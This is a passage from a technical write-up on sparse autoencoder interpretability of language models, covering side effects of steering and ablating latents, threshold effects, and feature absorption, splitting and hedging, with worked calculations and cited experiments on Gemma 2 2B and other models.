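Suppose again that $n = 2304$ and $N = 16{,}384$, that the decoder directions are random, and that each encoder direction equals its decoder direction. Steering one latent by $\alpha$ then raises about half of the other latents' scores and lowers the rest, typically by $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, or about $0.021\alpha$. By a normal approximation, about 44 of the 16,383 other latents shift by more than three times that amount, and the largest shift is between $0.08\alpha$ and $0.09\alpha$.

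The squared shifts of the other latents add up to about $7.1\alpha^2$ for random directions, and to $6.1\alpha^2$ if the dictionary is a tight frame. These totals are several times the squared length of the edit, $\alpha^2$, because the dictionary has 16,384 latents for only 2,304 dimensions, and each part of the edit is counted about seven times. So a large total spread over thousands of latents does not mean that the activation has moved far.

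Trained dictionaries are more crowded than random ones. Khan and colleagues measured 100 refusal-related latents in a dictionary of this size, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The cosine between a latent and its closest neighbor averaged 0.392, and the mean cosine with its 50 closest neighbors averaged 0.194. Random directions would give about 0.08 and 0.06. If readouts follow the decoder directions, steering one of these latents shifts the 50 closest neighbors alone by a total squared amount of at least $1.9\alpha^2$ on average, compared with $0.2\alpha^2$ in the random dictionary. These latents may be more crowded than most because they all concern one topic.

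### Thresholds

With the JumpReLU rule, an edit changes the output of latent $i$ by

$$\Delta z_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if it is off before and after} \\ \alpha\,(e_i \cdot d_j) & \text{if it is on before and after} \\ a_i + \alpha\,(e_i \cdot d_j) & \text{if it switches on} \\ -a_i & \text{if it switches off,} \end{cases}$$

where $a_i$ is the score before the edit. Most latents are off on any given input and far below their thresholds, so most of the shifts vanish. But a latent that crosses its threshold changes by much more than the shift in its score. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the score rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the output jumps from 0 to 0.51.

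How many latents switch depends on the dose $\alpha$. In the earlier example, the input has 50 active features of value 1, and every latent has a threshold of 0.5. Steering one more latent by $\alpha$ raises the typical interference at an inactive latent from $\sqrt{50/n}$ to $\sqrt{(50 + \alpha^2)/n}$. A dose of 1 therefore adds as much interference as one more active feature, and a dose of 10 adds as much as 100 more. The table shows the results for the random dictionary.

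| Dose $\alpha$ | Typical shift in a score | Scores that shift by more than 0.05 | Latents that fire although their feature is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 270 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 3,800 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 10,300 | 46 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 13,300 | 409 |

Each shift is proportional to the dose, but the two counts are not. Doubling the dose from 1 to 2 doubles every shift in the table but multiplies the number of shifts above 0.05 by 14. Duan's count of affected latents per unit of logit change uses the same 0.05 cutoff, so if later layers behave similarly, dividing by the logit change does not make different doses comparable.

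In a TopK SAE, an edit can switch off a latent that it does not overlap with. If steering brings the edited latent into the top $K$, the weakest latent already there drops out.

Experiments confirm that adding latent directions can switch off other latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes steering from real prompts along randomly chosen latent directions, with 50 trajectories per example. Although these edits only added to latents, some already active latents stopped firing. But this interference was not enough to explain how often latents disappeared between real prompts.

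Cutoffs can also hide an effect completely. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a steering test on a small model in which a learned direction matched the true feature but with the opposite sign. The test therefore pushed the wrong way, into a range where the output ReLU returns zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0.0.

### Effects on later layers

Let $g(x)$ be some quantity that the model computes from the edited activation, such as the score of a latent in a later layer or the logit of a token. For a small dose, a Taylor expansion gives

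$$g(x + \alpha d_j) - g(x) = \alpha\,\nabla g(x) \cdot d_j + \tfrac12 \alpha^2\, d_j^\top H(x)\, d_j + \dots,$$

where the Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of $g$. The first term is the approximation that Duan uses. For several quantities at once, their gradients form the rows of a Jacobian matrix $J$, and the first-order effect is $\alpha J(x)\, d_j$.

The approximation is exact for a score at the edited layer, where the gradient is always $e_i$ and the Hessian is zero. For a score at a later layer, it requires a small edit or a nearly linear model. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives first-order formulas for the effect of an edit on a transformer's feed-forward layers, and the omitted terms grow with the square of the edit's size. *First-Order Steering* (2026) similarly relies on a small Hessian.

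The gradient also depends on the input, so the same edit can help on one prompt and do nothing on another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. Similar prompts do show some regularity. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares the Jacobians of single layers on related prompts, such as prompts about dogs. A few directions dominated each Jacobian, and their strengths were very similar across prompts.

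Because the gradient varies, ablation and steering can disagree on average even when the first-order term is accurate. The average effect of ablating latent $j$ is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[z_j\,(\nabla g \cdot d_j)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}[z_j]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla g \cdot d_j] \;-\; \mathrm{Cov}\big(z_j,\, \nabla g \cdot d_j\big).$$

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that the covariance between the size of the edit and the gradient is zero when the steering dose is fixed. It may be nonzero with ablation. If the model is more sensitive to $d_j$ on the inputs where latent $j$ fires strongly, ablating the latent has a larger average effect than subtracting its mean activation everywhere.

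The same paper estimates the first-order effect by steering a short distance $\varepsilon$ in both directions and computing

$$\frac{g(x + \varepsilon d_j) - g(x - \varepsilon d_j)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

The second-order terms cancel in this difference. The step was a quarter of the standard deviation of the latent's score.

An edit with a small first-order effect can still have a large effect when the edit is made larger. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes moving gradually from one prompt's activation to another's after the first layer. The output barely changed within large regions, then changed sharply at their boundaries. Moving between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates changed sign along the way. Many gates can therefore change sign without much effect on the output.

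Probabilities can respond unevenly even if the logits are exactly linear in the dose. Suppose the logit of token $z$ rises by $m_z$ per unit of dose. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, then gives

$$\frac{dp_z}{d\alpha} = p_z\,(m_z - \bar m),$$

where $\bar m$ is the average of the slopes weighted by the current probabilities. As the dose increases, probability moves to tokens with steep slopes, so $\bar m$ rises. A token with an intermediate slope becomes more likely until $\bar m$ overtakes its own slope, after which it becomes less likely.

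Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that most tokens follow this pattern in a simplified transformer, and support their theory with experiments on eleven language models. They steer with differences between average activations. In their theory, the probabilities of tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower dose than those of tokens within it. A side effect measured as a probability can therefore grow and then shrink while the underlying shift keeps growing.

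### Dictionary geometry and the model's own directions

The model receives only the edited activation, and many different combinations of changes to the latents can produce the same edited activation. In the example of three feature vectors 120 degrees apart, the vectors add up to zero, so $\alpha w_1 = -\alpha w_2 - \alpha w_3$. Turning feature 1 up by $\alpha$ is the same edit as turning features 2 and 3 each down by $\alpha$. In a dictionary of 16,384 directions that span 2,304 dimensions, a 14,080-dimensional space of coefficient changes leaves the activation unchanged.

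Ablating a latent removes whatever value the encoder assigned to it, so the size of the ablation depends on which latent values are used to describe the activation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate a related problem in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. They computed a second set of latent values for the same activations and dictionary, using only latents that the encoder had activated. These values reconstructed the activations at least as well as the encoder's did.

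Zhang and colleagues then used both sets of values to edit a group of 12 latents in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the values in one sentence toward those in another to see whether the model would switch between "is" and "are". On 304 inputs, the encoder's values produced 175 switches. When the researchers rescaled the edits to equal total length, the new values failed to produce 11 of these switches and produced one additional switch. When they instead scaled each edit to change the output distribution by an equal amount, the two sets of values led to the same decision on all 304 inputs.

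Fixed-dose steering along $d_j$ avoids this problem because it adds the same vector whatever values the encoder assigns. But a decoder direction still predicts behavior only to the extent that it matches directions the model responds to. *Activation Flow* (2026) uses the fact that many directions have no first-order effect on a given set of logits. For two logits on one input, the Jacobian has two rows, so changes along 2,302 of the 2,304 dimensions leave both logits unchanged to first order. An edit can therefore shift thousands of latents without changing which of two answers the model prefers.

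The cosine between two latents also reveals little about whether they have similar effects. Suppose the gradient of some behavior has cosine $a$ with $d_1$, and $d_1$ has cosine $c$ with $d_2$. The cosine between the gradient and $d_2$ can be anything in the range

$$ac \pm \sqrt{(1 - a^2)(1 - c^2)} .$$

For $a = 0.3$ and $c = 0.39$, which is about the average $c$ that Khan and colleagues found for closest neighbors, the value can range from $-0.76$ to almost 1. It would be close to $ac$, or 0.12, if the part of $d_2$ perpendicular to $d_1$ did not affect the behavior. But that part distinguishes latent 2 from latent 1, and the model may respond strongly to it.

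There is some evidence that models treat SAE directions differently from arbitrary ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, changed activations at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B and measured the response near the end of the network. They found that small changes had almost no effect. For pairs of directions, they measured the smallest change along each direction, or along a mixture of the two, that produced a clear response.

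An exponent summarizes the results. A value of 2 means that the required size is the same for a mixture of two equally effective directions as for either one alone, and a higher value means that the mixture must be larger. The average exponent was 2.28 for the 33 most active latents and 2.03 for random directions.

An exponent of 2.28 means that an even mixture of two equally effective directions must be about 4% larger than either direction alone to have the same effect. The true difference may be larger, because inaccurate directions weaken the measured effect. In a small model with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the exact directions and dropped to 2.3 to 2.6 for directions at a cosine of about 0.8 to them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that mechanisms other than interference correction could explain why small changes have so little effect.

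### Five testable predictions

If overlap in the dictionary causes the side effects of single-latent edits, five predictions should hold. Some of them follow partly from algebra for scores at the edited layer, so the informative tests are in trained dictionaries, later layers and behavior.

**Unrelated latents shift, but only slightly.** Some shift is unavoidable, but it should typically be near $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$ for latents that overlap only by chance. One could test this on pairs of latents that have unrelated descriptions and are rarely active together. The prediction fails if their scores typically shift by several times $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$. Moderate doses should also leave most unrelated behaviors unchanged, because thresholds remove most small shifts. If such doses often caused large changes in unrelated behaviors, chance overlap would be a poor explanation for them.

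**Crowded latents cause more side effects.** The total squared shift is $\alpha^2$ times the sum of the squared overlaps, so editing a latent with many close neighbors should cause more side effects than editing an isolated one. Negative overlaps count as much as positive ones of the same size. Khan and colleagues argue that crowded latents require a lower dose when their neighbors promote the same behavior, so a fair test compares latents both at the same dose and at the same size of intended effect. The prediction fails if crowding has no relation to side effects in either comparison, or if isolated latents cause more of them.

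**Shifts are proportional to the dose until something crosses a threshold.** At low doses, doubling $\alpha$ should double the changes in later scores and logits, and reversing its sign should reverse them. This prediction does not apply to probabilities or to counts of affected latents. It fails if no range of doses shows this pattern.

Ablating an active latent and doubling its value change it by the same amount in opposite directions, so their effects should be equal and opposite in the proportional range. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites Lindsey's finding that ablation harmed model performance significantly more than doubling did. Edits as large as a latent's natural activation may therefore be outside the proportional range.

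**The effect of A on B can differ from the effect of B on A, so cosine alone can't predict both.** Steering A by 1 changes the score of B by $e_B \cdot d_A$, and steering B by 1 changes the score of A by $e_A \cdot d_B$, but the cosine of their decoder directions is the same in either order. Suppose the decoder directions are $d_A = (1, 0)$ and $d_B = (0.8, 0.6)$, with a cosine of 0.8, and the readouts are $e_A = (1, 0)$ and $e_B = (0, \tfrac53)$. Each readout returns 1 for its own direction. Steering B by 1 raises the score of A by 0.8, while steering A leaves the score of B unchanged.

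The test is to steer each member of many pairs by the same dose and measure the shift in the other's score, so that thresholds do not create a difference. Consistently unequal effects would refute the idea that decoder cosine determines side effects, but not the more general account based on $e_i \cdot d_j$, which allows for them.

**The minimum shift hardly rises as the dictionary gets wider.** According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the published dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B range from about 16,000 to about a million latents. The table shows the values from the bounds and the random model across this range. The first and last columns are for a tight frame, and the middle one is for random directions.

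| Latents | Root-mean-square shift in another latent | Latents that shift by more than $0.0625\alpha$ | Total squared shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | $0.0193\alpha$ | 44 | $6.1\alpha^2$ |
| 65,536 | $0.0205\alpha$ | 177 | $27\alpha^2$ |
| 1,048,576 | $0.0208\alpha$ | 2,800 | $454\alpha^2$ |

A dictionary 64 times as wide raises the root-mean-square shift by only 8%. The other two columns grow roughly in proportion to the number of latents, because each added latent is another measurement of the same edit. Adding the same vector produces the same model behavior at either width. Tests across widths should therefore compare the average shift per latent, or measure behavior directly.

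A test can refute the claim that side effects on unrelated latents stay near the floor, but not the floor itself, which is a theorem. The claim is false if the typical shift in those latents grows substantially with dictionary width while the model, layer and dose stay the same. It does not cover shifts in close neighbors. In Khan and colleagues' measurements, the average cosine between a latent and its closest neighbor rose from 0.392 to 0.547 when the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, whereas random directions would give a rise from about 0.08 to 0.09. Edits in wider dictionaries may therefore have more side effects because the latents are more crowded, even though the floor barely changes.

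## Absorption and splitting in dictionaries built from known features

Two latents can have similar decoder directions because the model stores their features in similar directions, or because SAE training made them similar. These causes are hard to tell apart in a language model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations, which they make by adding up feature directions they choose. In several of these tests the features are perpendicular, so any overlap between latents comes from the SAE. The worked edits below are original, as are the calculations marked as such.

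### Why absorption lowers the sparsity penalty

Take two perpendicular features of unit length. The parent, $w_1$, represents tokens that start with S, and the child, $w_2$, represents the token "short". The child is never active without the parent, so the activation is always $0$, $w_1$ or $w_1 + w_2$. Let $p_{10}$ be the probability of the parent alone and $p_{11}$ the probability of both.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, consider a family of SAEs for these data. Each has two latents, a plain ReLU and no biases, and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

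$$e_1 = w_1 - \delta w_2, \quad d_1 = w_1, \qquad e_2 = w_2, \quad d_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1 .$$

At $\delta = 0$, each latent matches one feature. As $\delta$ increases, the child latent writes more of the parent feature, and the parent latent fires less when the child feature is present.

| Input | Parent latent | Child latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | $1$ | $0$ | $w_1$ |
| $w_1 + w_2$ | $1 - \delta$ | $1$ | $(1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2$ |

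The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. The expected sum of the latent values, which the sparsity penalty multiplies by a constant, is

$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta).$$

This falls as $\delta$ rises, so within this family the training loss is lowest at full absorption.

Shi and colleagues note that the proof covers only one family of solutions and does not establish that the best solution overall involves absorption. The proof also allows $d_2$ to be longer than 1, although SAEs commonly fix the length of decoder directions. Neither limit changes the conclusion for these data (derived here). With unit-length directions, the child latent's value on a joint input must rise to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to keep the reconstruction exact. The sum of the two values is then $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which still decreases throughout, from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$.

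Full absorption is also the best solution of any kind in this setting. By the triangle inequality, a sum of unit directions with coefficients $z_i \ge 0$ has length at most $\sum_i z_i$. For a reconstruction of a given length, the penalty is therefore lowest when every active latent points along the reconstruction, and the error is lowest when the reconstruction points along the input. A latent that points along the input achieves both. There are only two nonzero inputs, $w_1$ and $w_1 + w_2$, so the best two-latent dictionary has one latent along each, which is full absorption. This holds for any penalty weight small enough that the latents still fire.

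Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition that any local optimum must satisfy when the penalty is on the sum of the latent values. The derivation allows a decoder bias and does not assume how the data arose. Suppose two latents have cosine $c$, and let $z_2$ be the value of latent 2 and $\bar z_2$ its mean over all inputs. Then $-c$ must lie within the range of $(z_2 - \bar z_2)/\bar z_2$ on inputs where latent 1 is off. If latent 2 fires only together with latent 1, this ratio is always $-1$ on those inputs, so $c$ would have to be 1. An optimum therefore cannot have separate latents for a parent and its child unless they point in the same direction. The theory covers ideal dictionary learning, in which the latent values do not have to come from a simple encoder.

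*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) links absorption to partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the loss. Training can get stuck at a partial minimum even when a better solution exists. In one of the paper's examples, the dictionary has one latent for Border Collies and another for the remaining dog breeds.

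### Edits to absorbed latents

The cosine between the two decoder directions is

$$\frac{d_1 \cdot d_2}{\|d_1\|\,\|d_2\|} = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}},$$

which reaches 0.707 at full absorption, although the features themselves are perpendicular. The table gives the strengths of the true features after each edit at $\delta = 1$, with steering along unit-length directions.

| Edit | Parent-only input: parent, child | Joint input: parent, child |
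|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Ablate the parent latent | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Ablate the child latent | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Steer the parent latent by $\alpha$ | $1+\alpha$, 0 | $1+\alpha$, 1 |
| Steer the child latent by $\alpha$ | $1+0.71\alpha$, $0.71\alpha$ | $1+0.71\alpha$, $1+0.71\alpha$ |

Ablating the "starts with S" latent has no effect on the token "short", so the model can still use the token's first letter. Ablating the "short" latent removes the first letter along with the word. Steering the child latent adds both features in equal amounts, while steering the parent latent adds only the parent. The cosine is symmetric, so it cannot show this difference.

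The overlaps between encoder and decoder directions sometimes can, but here they are both zero. For every $\delta$,

$$e_1 \cdot d_2 = \delta - \delta = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad e_2 \cdot d_1 = 0 .$$

Steering the child latent therefore leaves the parent latent's score unchanged. Running the encoder again on the edited activation would make the edit look perfectly selective, even though the parent feature had risen by $0.71\alpha$. A forecast from the SAE's weights would be wrong in the same way, because it predicts changes in latents, and absorbed latents no longer correspond to single features.

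To remove "short" from a joint input and keep its first letter, one has to switch the child latent off and the parent latent on. This selective edit works because, before scaling to unit length, $d_2 - d_1 = w_2$ at full absorption.

### Absorption without superposition

Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs to see whether they would learn the absorbed solution. They placed four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and gave the SAE four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the researchers made feature 1 fire only with feature 0, the latent for feature 1 absorbed the direction of feature 0, and the latent for feature 0 stopped firing when both features were present. The SAE still recovered the two independent features.

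Absorption was only partial when the parent feature's strength varied or when the child feature sometimes fired alone. Chanin and colleagues published a few latent values. If the decoder directions have unit length, those values determine the degree of absorption, the cosine and the effect of each ablation, all of which are calculated here.

| | Parent's strength varies | Child fires alone 5% of the time |
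|---|---|---|
| Parent latent on a joint input | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Child latent on a joint input | 1.27 | 1.05 |
| Implied $\delta$ | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Implied decoder cosine | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Share of the parent removed by ablating the parent latent | 22% | 67% |
| Share of the parent removed by ablating the child latent | 78% | 32% |

In both columns, the two shares add up to about 100%, as they should if the formulas describe what the SAE learned. Absorption also appeared in an SAE that limited the number of active latents instead of penalizing latent values. Absorption requires one fewer active latent on every joint input, and such an SAE can use the freed latent to reconstruct something else.

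Packing does not explain the side effects in these results. Four directions can fit into 50 dimensions without overlapping, and the four features did not overlap. The SAE still produced overlapping latents, and with them large side effects, because one feature never occurs without another. Giving the model more dimensions would reduce side effects caused by packing, but not these.

The same problem affects the prediction that crowded latents cause more side effects. If tests on a trained SAE confirm it, the reason may be that the model stores its features in overlapping directions, or that the SAE merged features the model keeps apart. A better test would also check whether the content of one latent implies that of its neighbor, as "short" implies "starts with S".

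### Splitting into overlapping children

Splitting can be described in a similar way. Suppose a broad feature $w$ comes in several varieties, each with its own extra direction $s_i$, and all these directions are perpendicular and of unit length. An SAE that has split the feature has one latent for each variety, with decoder direction

$$d_i = \frac{w + \varepsilon s_i}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}}, \qquad d_i \cdot d_j = \frac{1}{1 + \varepsilon^2} \quad (i \ne j).$$

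At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the cosine between any two children is 0.8.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyze features of this form when the training loss charges $\lambda$ for each active latent. If $k$ varieties are present at once, using a separate latent for each costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. A single latent along $w$ costs only $\lambda$ but leaves a squared error of $\varepsilon^2 k$. The single latent is therefore cheaper when

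$$\lambda > \frac{\varepsilon^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

They call this merging "absorption", although it goes in the opposite direction from the absorption described above. In trained TopK SAEs, the switch came within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the SAEs kept a latent for the broad feature alongside latents for the extra directions.

If only one variety can be present at a time, the formula gives no finite threshold. The loss is $\lambda$ with a split latent, $\lambda + \varepsilon^2$ with a single broad latent, and $2\lambda$ with a broad latent plus one for the extra direction. So if the dictionary has enough latents for one per variety, no sparsity penalty can prevent splitting (derived here).

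Ablating a split latent affects too few inputs, while steering with one affects too many. Suppose the broad feature has ten equally common varieties that never occur together. Ablating one child removes the broad feature from only 10% of the inputs that contain it. Steering the same child by $\alpha$ adds $0.89\alpha$ of the broad feature and $0.45\alpha$ of the specific one to every input. If the broad feature is base64 text and the child is base64 digits, an edit meant to add digits mostly adds base64. Steering all ten children equally works well for adding the broad feature, because their average direction has a cosine of 0.99 with $w$.

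Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this in the language model Pythia-160m. They added directions for categories and for their members to the activation at layer 6. Both kinds of direction had the same median effect on the logits for the category, while random directions had less effect.

A single pair with a cosine of 0.8 limits the coherence guarantee for the whole dictionary to one active feature, because $\tfrac12(1 + 1/0.8) = 1.125$. Any cosine of $\tfrac13$ or more does the same, including the 0.707 of a fully absorbed pair. Recovery can still succeed without the guarantee. For example, the ten children are linearly independent, so only one combination of them can produce a given activation. The readout $2.24\,s_i$ then gives the value of child $i$ with no interference from the others.

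### A thousand latents for two clusters

Splitting can also occur when the data contain no finer categories. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov and colleagues (2024) generated points in 100 dimensions from two clusters centered at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ has length 2. Each point is one of the two centers plus random noise with variance 1 in every dimension. The natural dictionary has two latents, one pointing toward each center, and an SAE with only two latents learns roughly this solution for some penalty weights.

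Makelov and colleagues compared the best version of this two-latent dictionary with one with 1,000 latents. They drew the larger dictionary's directions at random from the same two clusters instead of training it, so the comparison does not depend on a particular training set. The larger dictionary had a lower total loss at every penalty weight up to about 7, beyond which the two-latent dictionary hardly ever fired. When they trained SAEs with many latents, those SAEs also used many of them.

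The size of the noise explains much of this. A point has an average squared length of 104, and a dictionary containing only the direction of $\mu$ can account for at most 5 of that (calculated here). Almost all of the rest is noise, which 1,000 directions can partly reconstruct. The result therefore depends on activations having a large non-sparse component. In a language model, the part that a small dictionary misses may contain real features, in which case splitting could be useful.

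The split latents are also not crowded. Each random direction is one of the centers plus noise about five times as long, so $\varepsilon$ is about 5 in the formula for splitting. Two latents from the same cluster have an average cosine of 0.04, while unrelated directions in 100 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.1. A feature can therefore be spread over hundreds of latents without this being detectable from their decoder cosines.

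### Hedging in dictionaries that are too narrow

An SAE with fewer latents than there are features may have a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. It mixes correlated features into one latent. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature, the parent, fired 25% of the time. The other, the child, fired only with the parent, on a fifth of those occasions. Ideally, the latent would have tracked only the parent, but its encoder and decoder directions each contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent.

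The reconstruction error alone predicts this amount (calculated here). If the latent's direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the parent, the average squared length it can reconstruct is

$$p_{10}\cos^2\theta + p_{11}(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2,$$

which is largest when $\tan 2\theta = 2p_{11}/p_{10}$. With $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$, the angle is 13 degrees and the ratio of child to parent is 0.24. A stronger sparsity penalty does not help, because the child never makes the latent fire on additional inputs.

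Hedging can occur without a strict hierarchy. When the child could fire without the parent but was more likely to fire with it, the latent mixed in some of the child at a low penalty but not at a high one. When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent mixed in a negative amount of the child. An SAE with two latents recovered both features correctly in each case.

Editing the hedged latent from the 25% example affects both features. Steering it by $\alpha$ adds $0.97\alpha$ of the parent and $0.23\alpha$ of the child. Ablating it on a parent-only input removes nearly all of the parent but also pushes the child from 0 to $-0.22$. This dictionary has only one latent, so measuring overlap between latents could not have predicted the side effect.

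Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but creates more opportunities for absorption. Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and checking whether the old decoder directions lost components along the new ones. Hedging fell sharply as the dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero.

The same trade-off affects matryoshka SAEs, in which the first few latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own. This discourages absorption, but it makes those latents behave like a narrow SAE and hedge. Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder direction, while absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel. In an example with one parent and three children, Chanin and colleagues made them nearly cancel by giving the inner reconstruction a weight of 0.25, but no single weight works for every set of features.

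### Latents that match a feature but never fire

A latent may not fire when a feature is present, even if its decoder direction matches the feature almost perfectly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes tests on a small network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions, so this case does involve superposition. For every feature, a TopK SAE with four active latents had a decoder direction with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. But for two of the features, the matching latent never fired on 500 inputs containing the feature, although both absolute cosines were above 0.999.

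This happened because the network had stored some features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, for example, had a cosine of $-0.9998$. The SAE used one latent for both, and because latent values cannot be negative, that latent fired for feature 1 and never for feature 8. This can happen even when neither feature implies the other, and a better SAE would not avoid it, because it would only match the shared direction more closely.

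Ablating the shared latent has no effect on inputs that contain only feature 8. Steering the latent in the negative direction raises feature 8 by 310 times the average change in the other features. Steering it in the positive direction suppresses feature 8, a side effect that would never show up under ablation. If feature 8 is active at strength $t$, adding $\alpha$ of feature 1 reduces feature 8 to $t - \alpha$, or to zero if $\alpha > t$ (derived here).

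A lower-quality SAE with 13 active latents had more silent latents. In the original run, the closest latent never fired for 17 of the 22 features, mostly because other latents filled the 13 places. The paper's summary says these features passed the 0.90 test, but only about 11% of features passed it in SAEs of this kind, so the closest latents for most of the 17 were poor matches to begin with. In a later run, 18 features passed, and the matching latent was silent for three of them, all from opposite pairs.

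These counts all come from one small network and one training run per SAE. The same test on a published SAE for GPT-2-small used 83 concepts, whose directions had to be estimated from example prompts. With the required cosine lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a match, and one of the matching latents never fired.

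## Absorption and splitting measured in trained language models

Nobody has a list of the true features of a trained language model, so in *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues studied a property they could label without error, the first letter of a token. Most of their tests used Gemma 2 2B and its published SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

### Finding the latent for a letter

Gemma 2 2B can name a token's first letter if the prompt starts with a few solved examples, such as T for "tartan" and M for "mirth". Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at the token being spelled. A linear probe is a classifier that computes the inner product of an activation with a learned direction and compares it with a threshold. The learned direction is an estimate of the direction the model uses for that letter.

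The main latent for a letter is the one whose encoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with the probe. For each letter, one or two latents clearly stood out. Searching for the single latent that best predicts the letter gave nearly the same results.

The probes classified letters better than the main latents of any SAE. In SAEs with few active latents, the main latents rarely fired on wrong tokens but missed many right ones, and in SAEs with many active latents the reverse was true. Misses matter for editing because ablating a latent has no effect on tokens where it is inactive.

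Ordinary splitting accounts for some of the misses. One SAE at layer 0 has separate latents for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues count an extra latent as a split if adding it raises the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of target tokens that the classifier catches.

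### The token "short"

In a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an average of 59 active, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent. It has an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on the token "short". Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on variants such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

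Chanin and colleagues ablated latents one at a time on this token, keeping the SAE's error in place. They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the mean logit of the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. A drop of 6 divides the odds of S against a typical other letter by about 400 (calculated here, like the other figures in this subsection that compare directions or doses).

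A control experiment removed the probe direction from latent 1085 by projection and ablated what was left. The large effect disappeared, even though this edit is almost the same as ablating the whole latent. The latent's direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, so it keeps 99.3% of its length after the projection and turns by only 7 degrees. The effect on spelling therefore depends on a component with about 1.4% of the edit's squared length.

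Someone who already has an S probe can tell from decoder cosine that latent 1085 contains some of the S direction. The cosine is 0.12, almost six times the typical value of about 0.021 for random directions in 2,304 dimensions. The closest of 16,384 random directions to a given probe would still only have a cosine of about 0.08.

Someone who has only the dictionary probably can't identify this pair. The main latent has a cosine of about 0.6 with the probe. If the two latents share only the S direction, the cosine between their decoder directions is $0.6 \times 0.12$, or about 0.07, which is no higher than the closest chance match. Khan and colleagues measured refusal-related latents in a dictionary of the same size and found an average cosine of 0.194 with their 50 closest neighbors. Those latents are at a different layer, but a screen for high cosines would very likely miss this pair.

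The low cosine is still compatible with complete absorption. Full absorption gave a cosine of 0.707 in the two-feature example because the parent and child features were equally strong. If the parent has strength $r$ relative to the child, the absorbing latent's cosine with the parent is $r/\sqrt{1 + r^2}$. A cosine of 0.12 gives $r = 0.12$, so the parent is about eight times weaker than everything else the latent writes. The model evidently relies on this weak component when it spells the word.

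The size of the side effect also depends on the type of edit. Steering latent 1085 by a fixed dose $\alpha$ adds $0.12\alpha$ of the S direction, a fifth of what the same dose of latent 6510 would add. But ablating latent 1085 on "short" removes about as much of the S direction as ablating latent 6510 does on another S token. Comparing the two latents at a fixed dose would therefore make latent 1085 look much less relevant to spelling than it is on the inputs where it fires.

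### How often absorption happens

To measure absorption across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues turned the "short" case into a criterion.

1. Take the test tokens that a letter's probe classifies correctly but on which the main latent and all its splits are silent.
2. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on these tokens, using a gradient-based approximation.
3. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0.

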